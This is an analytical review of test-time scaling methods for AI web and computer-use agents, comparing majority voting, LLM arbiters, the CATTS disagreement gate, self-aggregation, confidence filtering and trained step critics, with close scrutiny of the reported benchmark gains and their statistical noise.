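On WebArena-Lite, the agent solved about seven more of the 165 tasks with ten candidates than with one, a gain of 4.4 points, but used nearly ten times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from the first five candidates, and going from 10 to 20 doubled token use without raising the success rate. If the 495 runs at each setting were independent, the standard error of the difference between one and ten candidates would be about three points. Running the same tasks in both conditions should reduce that error, but the gain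 is still not firmly established. Whether success levels off after ten candidates is also unclear. A separate analysis in the same paper gives voting a success rate of 42.8% with five candidates and 43.8% with 20, which would be a small further rise.

The gain may depend on the model. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the agent solved 34.5% of the WebArena-Lite tasks with a single candidate, 33.9% with a vote over three, and 34.5% with a vote over five. Using five candidates instead of one raised token use about fivefold, from 106,000 to 525,000 per task, without improving task success.

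On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell with every increase in N, the number of candidate actions. With twenty candidates, the agent solved about 23 fewer of the 300 tasks than with one, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. With one run per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop, but it could explain the 2.4-point drop with five candidates.

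Lee and colleagues also tried DeepConf, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words to filter candidates or give confident ones more weight. As the number of candidates rose from three to ten, success on Online-Mind2Web fell under all three confidence measures they tested, from 24.7% to 20.0%, from 22.3% to 18.7% and from 23.0% to 18.3%. On WebArena-Lite, two of the three variants improved by 3.6 points over the same range, and the third had the same success rate at three and ten candidates. The decline on live sites is therefore not limited to simple vote counting, though all of these runs used the same model.

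### How much merging contributed

Lee and colleagues tested merging on the 341 tasks of GoBrowse.

| Candidates per step | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| 32 | 80.1% | not reported |

Without merging, the agent solved about 11 fewer tasks with 32 candidates than with one, which is consistent with vote splitting. But there is only weak evidence that merging fixes the problem. With eight candidates, merging added 1.2 points, or about four tasks, and with 16 it added one task. Even with merging, the agent solved about eight fewer tasks with 16 candidates than with eight.

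The paper presents the benefit as a rise from 80.1% to 84.5% with eight candidates, but the 80.1% comes from 32 candidates without merging. The paper also highlights the forum tasks, where success rose from 84.8% with one candidate to 94.9% with eight. Over the same change, success fell by about three points on both the GitLab and the shopping tasks. These differences combine the effects of merging and voting.

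At this success rate, a single score on 341 tasks has a standard error of about two points. The noise is also visible in the main GoBrowse runs, where the agent with one candidate solved 86.9% of the tasks instead of 83.3%, a larger difference than any effect of merging in the test. Merging still makes sense because "N/A" and "Not found" mean the same thing and should be counted together, but how many tasks it saves is unclear.

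### Why voting may have failed on live sites

Lee and colleagues suggest that votes on Online-Mind2Web were probably split among actions with the same meaning but different wording, but the agent was already merging such actions in these runs. Split votes could explain the fall only if the deduplicator missed many equivalent actions, or if the candidates included different actions that would each have worked, such as searching for a product and opening its category. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often either happened. Running the same tasks with and without merging would test the first possibility, and examining the losing candidates would test the second.

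Another explanation is that the model was often more likely to propose a wrong action than a right one. In that case, the vote gets less accurate as candidates are added. If the model picks the right one of two options 40% of the time, a vote of 21 is right only about 17% of the time. The success rate on Online-Mind2Web similarly fell steadily. With five candidates, the agent solved 27.4% of the tasks when an extra model call chose the action and 20.2% when a vote did, which suggests that a better action than the vote's choice was often available. But a better selector would also help if several good actions had split the vote, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

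Task length may have contributed. Runs were longer on Online-Mind2Web than on WebArena-Lite, so a vote had more chances to select a wrong action. But the benchmarks also differ in their websites, difficulty and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Comparing short and long tasks within Online-Mind2Web would be a better test, but Lee and colleagues do not report results by task length.

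Voting could also trap an agent in a loop, though the scaffold checks for repeated actions that have no effect. The token counts suggest that looping was not widespread. Tokens per task, divided by the number of candidates, stay between about 169,000 and 180,000 at every setting. This figure should have changed more if voting had made runs much longer or made agents give up much earlier. However, the average could hide some runs that became longer and others that became shorter.

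Finally, live websites can change between runs. Each setting was run only once, so such changes may account for part of the fall, though they would be unlikely to cause a decline at every increase in N. A preference for wrong actions is the simplest of these explanations for the pattern, but the study tests none of them directly.

### Larger gains on recorded pages

Fan and colleagues measured voting as a baseline for their own selection method. They gave each selector the same nine candidates per step: the greedy action and eight samples at temperature 1.0. A step counts as correct on Multimodal-Mind2Web, the set of recorded web tasks, if the element, the operation and any typed value are all correct. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would get.

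| Model | Greedy action | Majority vote | Region vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 63.2% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 47.8% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3% | 20.4% | 23.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.9% | 60.2% | 60.7% | not reported |

Voting improved every model, by 1.1 to 4.5 points with a simple count and by 2.5 to 4.5 with region voting. These gains are per step and do not translate directly into task success, because tests on recorded pages don't measure how one wrong action affects later ones. For the three smaller models, a simple count closed only 6% to 18% of the gap between the greedy action and a perfect selector.

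Fan and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of recorded steps from phones, tablets, websites and desktops. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gained the most from voting, rising from 67.8% with the greedy action to 71.8% with a simple count and 72.7% with region voting. The two GUI-R1 models, which were trained to operate screens, gained between 0.1 and 1.2 points.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained more, rising from 46.7% to 48.3% with a simple count and to 51.1% with region voting. Much of that gain may have little to do with agreement among candidates. The scoring script could not parse 17% to 43% of the model's greedy answers as actions, depending on the test set. Replacing each malformed answer with the first well-formed candidate gave 50.4%, better than the simple count and close to region voting. A scaffold like Lee and colleagues', which rejects invalid replies and asks again, already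 gets this benefit without a vote.

### How often a vote changes the action

A vote can affect the outcome only when it selects a different action from the one the agent would have taken. In the WebArena-Lite runs with ten candidates, Lee and colleagues found that all the candidates agreed on about 40% of steps and that the winning action had 76% of the votes on average. Agreement can be much weaker on phones. *AppDeltaWorld* (2026), which used votes as a training signal for a phone agent, found that the largest group of agreeing samples contained only 3.3 of eight on average, and concluded that agreement alone was not yet a strong enough signal.

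The effect of voting also depends on whether it replaces a single random sample or the greedy action. If the winning action has 76% of the votes on average, a single random sample differs from it on about 24% of steps. The greedy action differs from it less often. Fan and colleagues tested two models live on AndroidWorld and on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks that they ran inside an Android emulator. The candidates included at least two different actions on 50% to 85% of steps, depending on the model and benchmark, but the winning action differed from the greedy action on only 7% to 10% of steps.

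The two studies may be hard to compare partly because Lee and colleagues measure the vote against a single sampled action, so some of their gain on WebArena-Lite could come from avoiding unlucky samples. An agent that runs at temperature 0 might get some of that gain without extra candidates, but not necessarily all of it, because the greedy action follows a single chain of reasoning and may differ from the action most chains lead to.

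In the live runs, the vote was especially unlikely to stop an agent from ending a task. On about 145 steps, the greedy action would have ended the run and at least one other candidate would have continued it. The vote resulted in continuing on only about ten of those steps, all with the same model. Many of the decisions to stop may have been right, but a vote would rarely prevent a wrong one.

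## When should a model be allowed to overrule the vote?

A majority vote ignores the page and what the agent has already tried. An arbiter, an extra language-model call that picks one of the candidates to execute, can take both into account, but it may reject a good action that almost every sample proposed.

### How an arbiter chooses

In the scaffold that Lee and colleagues built, the arbiter comes after the deduplicator, so it compares groups of equivalent actions instead of individual replies. It receives the user's task, the previous actions, the current page as simplified HTML and a numbered list with one action from each group. The prompt gives it five criteria:

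- The action should make concrete progress on the task.
- It should target a visible, relevant element of the page.
- It should not repeat a failed or redundant action.
- It should fit the page and the previous actions.
- The browser must be able to execute it.

The arbiter writes out its reasoning, then the number of its choice and a confidence between 0 and 1. It is the same model as the agent, so any gain has to come from comparing the options side by side. In the paper's formula, the arbiter also receives the vote counts, but the prompt in the appendix does not list them. Without them, the arbiter can't distinguish an action that nine candidates proposed from one that a single candidate proposed.

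The scaffold can also poll several arbiters. If $c_j$ is the choice of arbiter $j$ and there are $K$ of them, it executes

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[c_j = a]$$

This is a majority vote over judgements instead of proposals, so a larger $K$ only reinforces the arbiter model's most frequent choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

### GTA1, a judge for desktop agents

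*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this design for a desktop agent. A planner reads the screenshot and the history and proposes K actions in words, such as "click the blue button". A judge, which can be the same model, picks one proposal. If the chosen action is a click, a smaller model trained to find coordinates locates the target. Because the judge compares descriptions, the scaffold needs no rule for merging clicks that land a few pixels apart.

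GTA1's judge receives the reasoning behind each proposal as well as the action. Its prompt notes that some proposals may be similar and includes an instruction not to choose based on how many are alike, which is the opposite of a majority vote.

With OpenAI's o3 as both planner and judge, the agent achieved these success rates on OSWorld, the benchmark of 369 desktop tasks:

| Step limit | One proposal per step | Eight proposals and a judge |
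|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 45.2% |

The gains are about eight tasks at 50 steps and seven at 100. A single score on 369 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so neither gain is firmly established. In the table, eight proposals over 50 steps did as well as one over 100 steps. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as planner and judge made a much larger difference, raising the success rate from 53.1% to 61.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

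Yang and colleagues also tested a smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with 1, 8, 16 and 32 proposals. Sampling multiple proposals improved its success rate at all three step limits (15, 50 and 100). With 32 proposals, it solved more tasks in 15 steps than in 100 steps with a single proposal. The gain was largest at 50 steps. Some tasks can't be finished in 15 steps, and 100 steps give the agent enough room to recover from mistakes without a judge's help.

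In one recorded example, the agent had to find a flight from Dublin, but the departure field contained London Stansted. With one proposal per step, the agent failed several times to correct the field, then scrolled through the wrong results looking for a ticket. It kept correcting the search when a judge was used.

### The arbiter on web tasks

Lee and colleagues tested their arbiter with five candidates per step. The table adds their results for a single candidate.

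| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| One arbiter | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 arbiters | 44.2% | 645,000 | 26.3% | 1.4 million |
| 10 arbiters | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
| 20 arbiters | 42.0% | 1.4 million | 29.3% | 2.8 million |

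On WebArena-Lite, one arbiter beat the vote by 0.4 points, or two of 495 runs. It used fewer tokens even though it adds a call, which suggests its runs were shorter. On Online-Mind2Web, it beat the vote by 7.2 points, or about 22 of the 300 tasks, but the vote there scored 2.4 points below a single candidate. The arbiter's gain over a single candidate was therefore 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points because each method had only one run.

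An arbiter also produced small gains with other models. On WebArena-Lite with five candidates, it raised the success rate from 42.2% to 43.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 34.5% to 35.8% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

The rise up to ten arbiters and the fall at twenty look like a pattern, and Lee and colleagues take the fall as a sign that arbitration can do harm. Their full set of WebArena-Lite results makes chance a likelier explanation:

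| Arbiters polled | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 42.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 44.2% | 44.6% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| 10 | 43.4% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 45.7% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% |

Twenty arbiters gave the worst result with five candidates and the best with three. The averages differ by less than half a point, so polling more arbiters had no measurable effect on this benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, ten arbiters solved ten more tasks than a single arbiter but used more than twice as many tokens. A single run can't establish a difference of that size. On GoBrowse, going from one arbiter to twenty raised the success rate from 88.6% to 89.6% and more than tripled token use.

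### Rewriting candidates and measuring confidence

Recursive self-aggregation doesn't choose among the candidates. It asks the model to combine them into better ones. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Sample N answers to the question.
2. Draw K of them at random, show them to the model with the question, and ask for an improved answer. Do this N times, which gives N new answers.
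3. Repeat the second step for a set number of rounds, starting each time from the latest answers.
4. Return one of the final answers, chosen at random or by a vote.

The method can reuse a correct intermediate step from an answer that is wrong overall. Venkatraman and colleagues developed it for problems such as competition mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%.

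Lee and colleagues found no such gain for single browser actions. With 16 candidates, groups of four and four rounds, the agent solved 43.6% of WebArena-Lite tasks and needed 80 model calls per step. It solved 43.2% by voting over ten candidates, which took 10 calls, and 44.0% with one arbiter, which took 11. Smaller versions of the method scored between 41.0% and 42.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the right action depends on how the website will behave, which the model can't find out by rewriting its proposals. Unlike a mathematical argument, a proposal to click "Reports" doesn't contain everything needed to check it, because it doesn't show what is behind the link.

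DeepConf, which filters or weights candidates by the model's confidence, calculates that confidence from token probabilities. At each position $i$ in the text, let $p_i^{(1)}, \dots, p_i^{(k)}$ be the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens. The token confidence is

$$c_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i^{(j)}$$

The formula gives a higher score when the model is more confident, even though a high probability makes its own term small. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when one token is very likely, the others have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms dominate the average. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens than ordinary voting without losing accuracy, partly because it stops weak chains of reasoning early.

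On WebArena-Lite, the best version of DeepConf scored 43.8% with ten candidates, compared with 43.2% for a plain vote, and used a tenth fewer tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, its best score was 24.7%, below the arbiter's 27.4%, but it used only three candidates and half as many tokens. It did better on GoBrowse's short tasks, reaching 90.3% with 20 candidates.

DeepConf may suit web agents poorly because it works by finding weak passages in long chains of reasoning. The original version averages confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used windows of 64 tokens for shorter problems. If a chain is shorter than the window, as the reasoning before a click can easily be, the score is just the average confidence of the whole chain. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial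 models do not provide.

### When an arbiter overrules a strong majority

In one WebArena-Lite run, an agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten candidates correctly proposed scrolling down, since the category was further down the page. The arbiter instead chose the tenth, which was to click "Pantry Staples". The agent ended up in the wrong category and failed the task.

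Lee and colleagues looked for similar cases in 495 runs with an arbiter. They counted a step as an override of a strong consensus if the leading action led the runner-up by more than 70 percentage points and the arbiter chose something else. Runs with at least one such override succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the other runs (p = 0.026). The success rate was 36.6% with exactly one override and 29.6% with two or more.

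These figures show a correlation, and hard tasks may cause both the overrides and the failures. A confusing page can mislead the arbiter and also make the task hard to finish. Agents that are lost also tend to produce long runs, which have more steps where an override can happen. The significance test treats the 495 runs as independent, although they are three attempts at each of 165 tasks. A direct test would restart the agent from the same page twice, once with the majority's action and once with the arbiter's, and compare the outcomes.

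The definition also limits where the finding applies. With five candidates, a lead of more than 70 points requires all five to agree, which leaves the arbiter no alternative. With ten, only a nine-to-one split qualifies. The harmful overrides must therefore come from runs with ten or more candidates, but most of the headline results use five.

Lee and colleagues also compared the arbiter with the vote, grouping tasks by how much the candidates disagreed on average. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than the vote on tasks with low disagreement and four to six points better on tasks with higher disagreement. This is more useful evidence than the count of overrides because it compares the two methods directly. However, the grouping relies on disagreement measured during the runs, which depends partly on which method was choosing the actions.

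### Vote entropy, vote margin and CATTS

If arbiters help on disputed steps and do harm on settled ones, a scaffold should call them only when the candidates disagree. Lee and colleagues named this method Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling, or CATTS. It measures disagreement in one of two ways. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of votes for action $a$ at step $t$, the vote entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\log p_t(a)$$

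and the vote margin is the gap between the two largest shares:

$$\Delta_t = p_t(a^{(1)}) - p_t(a^{(2)})$$

Entropy is zero when all candidates agree and grows as the votes spread over more actions. The margin is one when all agree and zero when the two leading actions tie. CATTS turns either measure into an uncertainty score $U_t$, which is $H_t$ or $1-\Delta_t$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

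$$a_t = \begin{cases}\text{the majority's action} & \text{if } U_t \le \tau\\ \text{the arbiter's choice} & \text{if } U_t > \tau\end{cases}$$

For the grocery example, with votes split 9–1, the entropy with natural logarithms is

$$H = -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

and the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so $1-\Delta$ is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions keep the majority's action, and the agent scrolls down.

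Suppose instead that four candidates search for a product, three open a category and three open a menu. Then

$$H = -0.4\ln 0.4 - 2 \times 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 1.09$$

The margin is only 0.1, so $1-\Delta$ is 0.9. Both versions call the arbiter, which is sensible because one changed vote could have reversed the result.

The two measures can also disagree. A 5–5 split has a margin of 0 but an entropy of only 0.69, while a 6–1–1–1–1 split has a margin of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.23. An entropy threshold of 0.7 would therefore call the arbiter for the 6–1–1–1–1 split, which has a clear winner, but not for the tie. Two different actions can never produce an entropy above ln 2, about 0.693, so with five candidates this threshold calls the arbiter exactly when there are three or more different proposals.

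On WebArena-Lite, failed runs had higher entropy and smaller margins than successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. The gate called the arbiter on about 40% to 60% of steps. The scaffold still has to sample every candidate before it can measure disagreement, so with five candidates, skipping the arbiter saves at most one of the six main calls in a step.

### What CATTS achieved

With the best threshold for each version and five candidates per step, Lee and colleagues report the following results.

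| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATTS with entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS with margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, the best score is 5.5 points above voting, 5.1 above an arbiter at every step, and 9.1 above a single candidate. On Online-Mind2Web, it is 11.8 points above voting, 4.6 above an arbiter at every step, and 9.4 above a single candidate. The paper highlights the 11.8-point gain over voting, but a developer whose agent now uses a single candidate would gain at most 9.4 points.

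On WebArena-Lite, CATTS used fewer tokens than voting, again probably because its runs were shorter, but more than four times as many as a single candidate. On Online-Mind2Web, it used more than five times as many as a single candidate. On GoBrowse, the margin version with ten candidates reached 90.4%, compared with 88.0% for voting and 86.9% for a single candidate, but used eight times as many tokens as the single candidate.

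The appendix also reports results on WebArena-Lite for two newer models, again with five candidates. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the margin version with a threshold of 0.5 scored 44.0%, against 43.2% for an arbiter at every step and 42.2% for voting. With a threshold of 0.8, it no longer beat the arbiter. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, CATTS scored 40.6%, compared with 35.8% for the arbiter and 34.5% for both voting and a single candidate. These tests are valuable because the threshold of 0.5 had already done well with the original model. The Qwen scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, which suggests one run per method. The lead over the arbiter would then be eight tasks in a single run.

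### How much of the gain is luck?

Lee and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same tasks they used to report results, trying seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 for each version and each number of candidates. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. On WebArena-Lite, a single task changes the score by 0.6 points. Each threshold was probably run only once, because every score in the sweep corresponds to a whole number of tasks, whereas averages over three runs would usually include thirds.

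Some settings in the sweep are the same rule, so comparing their scores gives a measure of the luck. With five candidates, the smallest possible disagreement is 4–1, which gives $1-\Delta = 0.4$. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore both leave 4–1 splits to the vote and send all other disagreements to the arbiter. They scored 45.5% and 47.9%, and the higher score is the headline result.

When the threshold is low enough that every disagreement goes to the arbiter, CATTS is equivalent to using an arbiter at every step, because the arbiter has no choice to make when all candidates agree. The table lists the settings for which this holds.

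| Candidates | Arbiter at every step | Equivalent entropy thresholds | Equivalent margin thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.0% | 0.2 to 0.6: 44.2%, 43.0%, 46.7%, 43.0%, 44.2% | 0.2 to 0.6: 44.8%, 43.6%, 46.1%, 43.0%, 43.6% |
| 5 | 42.8% | 0.2 to 0.5: 43.0%, 44.2%, 45.5%, 45.5% | 0.2 and 0.3: 45.5%, 45.5% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 0.2 and 0.3: 47.9%, 46.7% | none |

With ten candidates, the best entropy threshold was 0.2. A 9–1 split has an entropy of 0.33, so at this threshold CATTS would have called the arbiter in the grocery example, the case it is supposed to prevent. The threshold still matched the best score in the whole sweep.

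The equivalent settings all matched or beat the arbiter baseline, by 1.7 points on average. That may be chance, or the two sets of runs may have differed in a way the paper does not describe. Either way, comparing settings within the sweep is safer. With three candidates, the settings that send every disagreement to the arbiter averaged 44.2%, and those that send only some averaged 44.5%. With five candidates, the averages were 44.9% and 45.4%, and with ten they were 47.3% and 45.2%. These WebArena-Lite results therefore give little evidence that sending the arbiter fewer disagreements raises the success rate.

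Lee and colleagues answer the concern about thresholds partly by reporting that the average over all thresholds is 45.6%, 2.4 points above voting. That figure matches the average of the seven margin thresholds with five candidates. Across all 56 settings in the sweep, the average is 44.9%, which is 2.4 points above the average for voting and 1.7 points above the average for one arbiter at every step. There is therefore still a gain over voting without picking the best threshold, but it is less than half the headline gain.

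The second answer is a calibration study with ten candidates per step. The procedure draws a random 10% to 50% of the tasks, picks the threshold that did best on them, and applies it to the whole benchmark. It repeats this 200 times and measures how far the result falls short of the best threshold's result on the whole benchmark. With a tenth of the tasks, the average shortfall was about one point on WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, it was 1.1 points for entropy and 1.8 for the margin.

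Many thresholds performed about equally well in the study, so a developer does not need to find the exact best one. On WebArena-Lite, even a threshold picked at random would have fallen short of the best by only 1.7 points for entropy and 1.3 for the margin, and tuning on 16 tasks gained less than a point over a random choice. The final scores also include the tasks used for tuning, and all 200 rounds reuse the same recorded runs, so a lucky run can raise a threshold's score both when the procedure picks it and when it evaluates it. The same problem affects the claim that separate thresholds for each website do even better, because each of those thresholds relies on a handful of tasks. The study can't show whether CATTS would beat using an arbiter at every step in new runs.

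On Online-Mind2Web, the lead over voting is more than three standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise. The lead over a single candidate is about 2.6 standard errors before adjusting for the choice of the best threshold. The lead over an arbiter at every step is 14 tasks, or little more than one standard error. Each method had only one run, on websites that change over time. Repeating the runs with a threshold fixed in advance would do more to show whether these leads are real than further calibration would.

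### What a stronger arbiter can do

In the Berkeley experiments, the arbiter is no more capable than the agent whose actions it judges. Studies of terminal agents, which type commands instead of clicking on pages, have tested more capable arbiters. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) sampled eight commands per step from a small model, TMAX-9B, and changed only the method of choosing among them.

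| Selector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, one command per step | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, shown the whole list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing two commands at a time | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shown the whole list | 68.0% |

The small model proposed commands good enough to succeed 68% of the time, but it could not recognise them when it read the list. This resembles the small gains from the Berkeley arbiter, which also reads a list written by the same model. Comparing commands in pairs made the choice easier, but eight candidates require 28 comparisons, which added about 126,000 output tokens per run, compared with 600 for a single reading of the list. After training, about two thirds of the selector's clear errors came from misjudging what a command would do or whether it could run.

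*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) tests larger models on a harder set of 89 terminal tasks. The selector sees the full history and the proposed commands, but not the reasoning behind them. Its prompt tells it to mark down commands that have already failed and attempts to finish too early. With eight candidates, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 55.2%, and the share of attempts ending in a wrong submission fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. A majority vote seldom stops an agent from finishing too soon, so an explicit instruction may be more effective. The agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, because the selector preferred commands that changed or tested something over commands that only inspected files.

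The stronger model K2-Horizon-375B gained less, rising from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and to 76.7% with eight. Selection required 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens, depending on the models and the number of candidates. Bhandari and colleagues suggest, but don't test, sampling and selecting only at a few turns. This would save more than CATTS does, because CATTS still samples every candidate at every step.

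A strong selector might work better as the agent. Kimi-K3, one of the two selectors in that study, solves about 88% of the same tasks when it issues the commands itself, though with different software around it. K2-Horizon with a selector reached at most 78%. Using a stronger model only to select makes sense if it is too expensive to have it write every action, but it still has to read the history at every turn.

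## Do critics that inspect the page or predict its next state choose better?

A critic scores each candidate action separately, and the scaffold executes the highest-scoring one. An arbiter, by contrast, has to compare a long list at once. Critics trained to judge single steps have raised task success on sandboxed websites, and a critic that sees each click drawn on the screenshot has outperformed voting on phone tasks and small web tasks. Predicting the next page before choosing an action has helped much less. A weak critic can lead the agent to choose worse actions than it would without a critic.

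### Scoring progress against a checklist

In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and a second model can pick the best one. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that a web agent can't buy eight plane tickets and keep the best booking, so a critic for the web has to judge each action before the browser executes it. A critic that scores single steps is usually called a process reward model.

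Their critic, Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of a few subgoals. For each candidate action, it then reads the checklist and the page, writes a short assessment, and answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress" for every subgoal. The score uses the probabilities of these answers, which makes ties between candidates less likely. With $L$ subgoals, the score of action $a$ on page $o$ is

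$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

The critic can also write several assessments and average their scores.

Suppose an agent looking for January's bestsellers has already filled in the dates, and the checklist has three subgoals: open the report, set the period, and read off the top three products. If the candidate action is to click the button that runs the report, the critic assigns a 100% probability that the first two subgoals are complete and an 80% probability that the third is "In Progress", so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.80. If the candidate is to end the run with a guess, the probability that the third is "In Progress" is only 10%, and the score is 0.68. Both candidates get full credit for the first two subgoals, so their scores differ only because of the third.

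The training data consist of 40,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected action. The preferred actions come from annotators, who wrote and carried out tasks on websites from the Mind2Web collection. GPT-4o wrote the checklists from these demonstrations. The checklists are deliberately coarse, so setting two filters, in either order, counts as one subgoal, "filtering".

To collect rejected actions, Kim and colleagues had several models propose candidates at each step and kept up to five that differed from the annotator's action. Some of these would also have worked, such as clicking on a search box instead of typing into it directly. The researchers used rules to filter out such cases where possible, but any that remained would have taught the critic to reject a good action.

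### How well does Web-Shepherd rank actions?

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test critics without running an agent. Each page comes with one preferred action and four rejected ones. The benchmark has 707 examples from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. Its strictest measure counts a task as correct only if the critic ranks the preferred action first at every step. A more lenient measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages one divided by the rank of the preferred action. Ordering the five actions at random would give a mean reciprocal rank of 45.7%.

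| Critic, reading text only | Mean reciprocal rank, WebArena | Every step right, WebArena | Every step right, Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 34.4% | 5% | 0% to 13.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 60.0% | 15% | 5.0% to 12.8% |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 69.7% | 15% | 5.1% to 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 91.1% | 60% | 43.6% to 55.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 97.8% | 85% | 51.3% to 61.2% |

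The last column gives the range over three sets of Mind2Web tasks. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini ranked the WebArena actions worse than chance. The checklist helped it a great deal, but it still scored far below the trained critics. The percentages for whole WebArena tasks are all multiples of five, which suggests there were only 20 tasks. If so, the larger Web-Shepherd's lead over the smaller one there is about five tasks.

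Adding screenshots to the text did not reliably help. With screenshots, the smaller Web-Shepherd got fewer whole tasks right on all three Mind2Web sets and about one more on WebArena.

### Does better ranking lead to more completed tasks?

Kim and colleagues then let the critics choose among five candidates per step on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Critic | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
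|---|---|---|
| None, one candidate | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not reported |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

With the larger Web-Shepherd, the GPT-4o-mini agent solved 18 more tasks than with a single candidate, and the GPT-4o agent solved 13 more. If the runs were independent, these gains would be about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors. The smaller version also helped both agents, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The GPT-4o-mini agent's 10.9-point gain is over having no critic, although the abstract describes it as a lead over a prompted critic. The lead over the prompted critic with a checklist is 10.3 points.

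Poor scores from a prompted critic can make an agent do worse than it does with no critic. When GPT-4o-mini was the critic and had no checklist, the GPT-4o-mini agent lost 13 of the 39 tasks it had solved on its own. The GPT-4o agent lost eight tasks even when the same critic had a checklist.

The table doesn't include a majority vote over the same five candidates. Lee and colleagues gained 3.6 points from such a vote on this benchmark, though with a different agent, so a vote might achieve part of Web-Shepherd's gain without a critic. Both agents are also old models, and a stronger agent makes fewer of the mistakes that a small critic can catch.

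Kim and colleagues examined the critic's errors and found that it often misjudged what an action would lead to. For instance, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent was looking for. It also misread the effects of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them, and it included features in the checklist that the website didn't offer, such as a filter.

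### Critics outside the domain they learned

A trained critic may have learned to recognize good web browsing specifically, or sensible actions more generally. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that call software tools instead of clicking on pages. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a run, a correct call and a plausible wrong one. Some of the wrong calls are single departures from a correct run. Others come from complete failed runs, where a language model located the first error and wrote a correction. Three more models then checked the pairs, and their judgments matched human judgments on 96 of 100 sampled cases.

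The larger Web-Shepherd scored 49.2%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so its skill on web pages did not carry over. The general models GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.4% and 75.1%.

A four-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on tool calls scored highest, at 78.6%. Its lead comes from one of the four sources of test cases, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%. Part of its training data came from the same source, though from different tasks. On the other three sources, it averaged 76.0%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.

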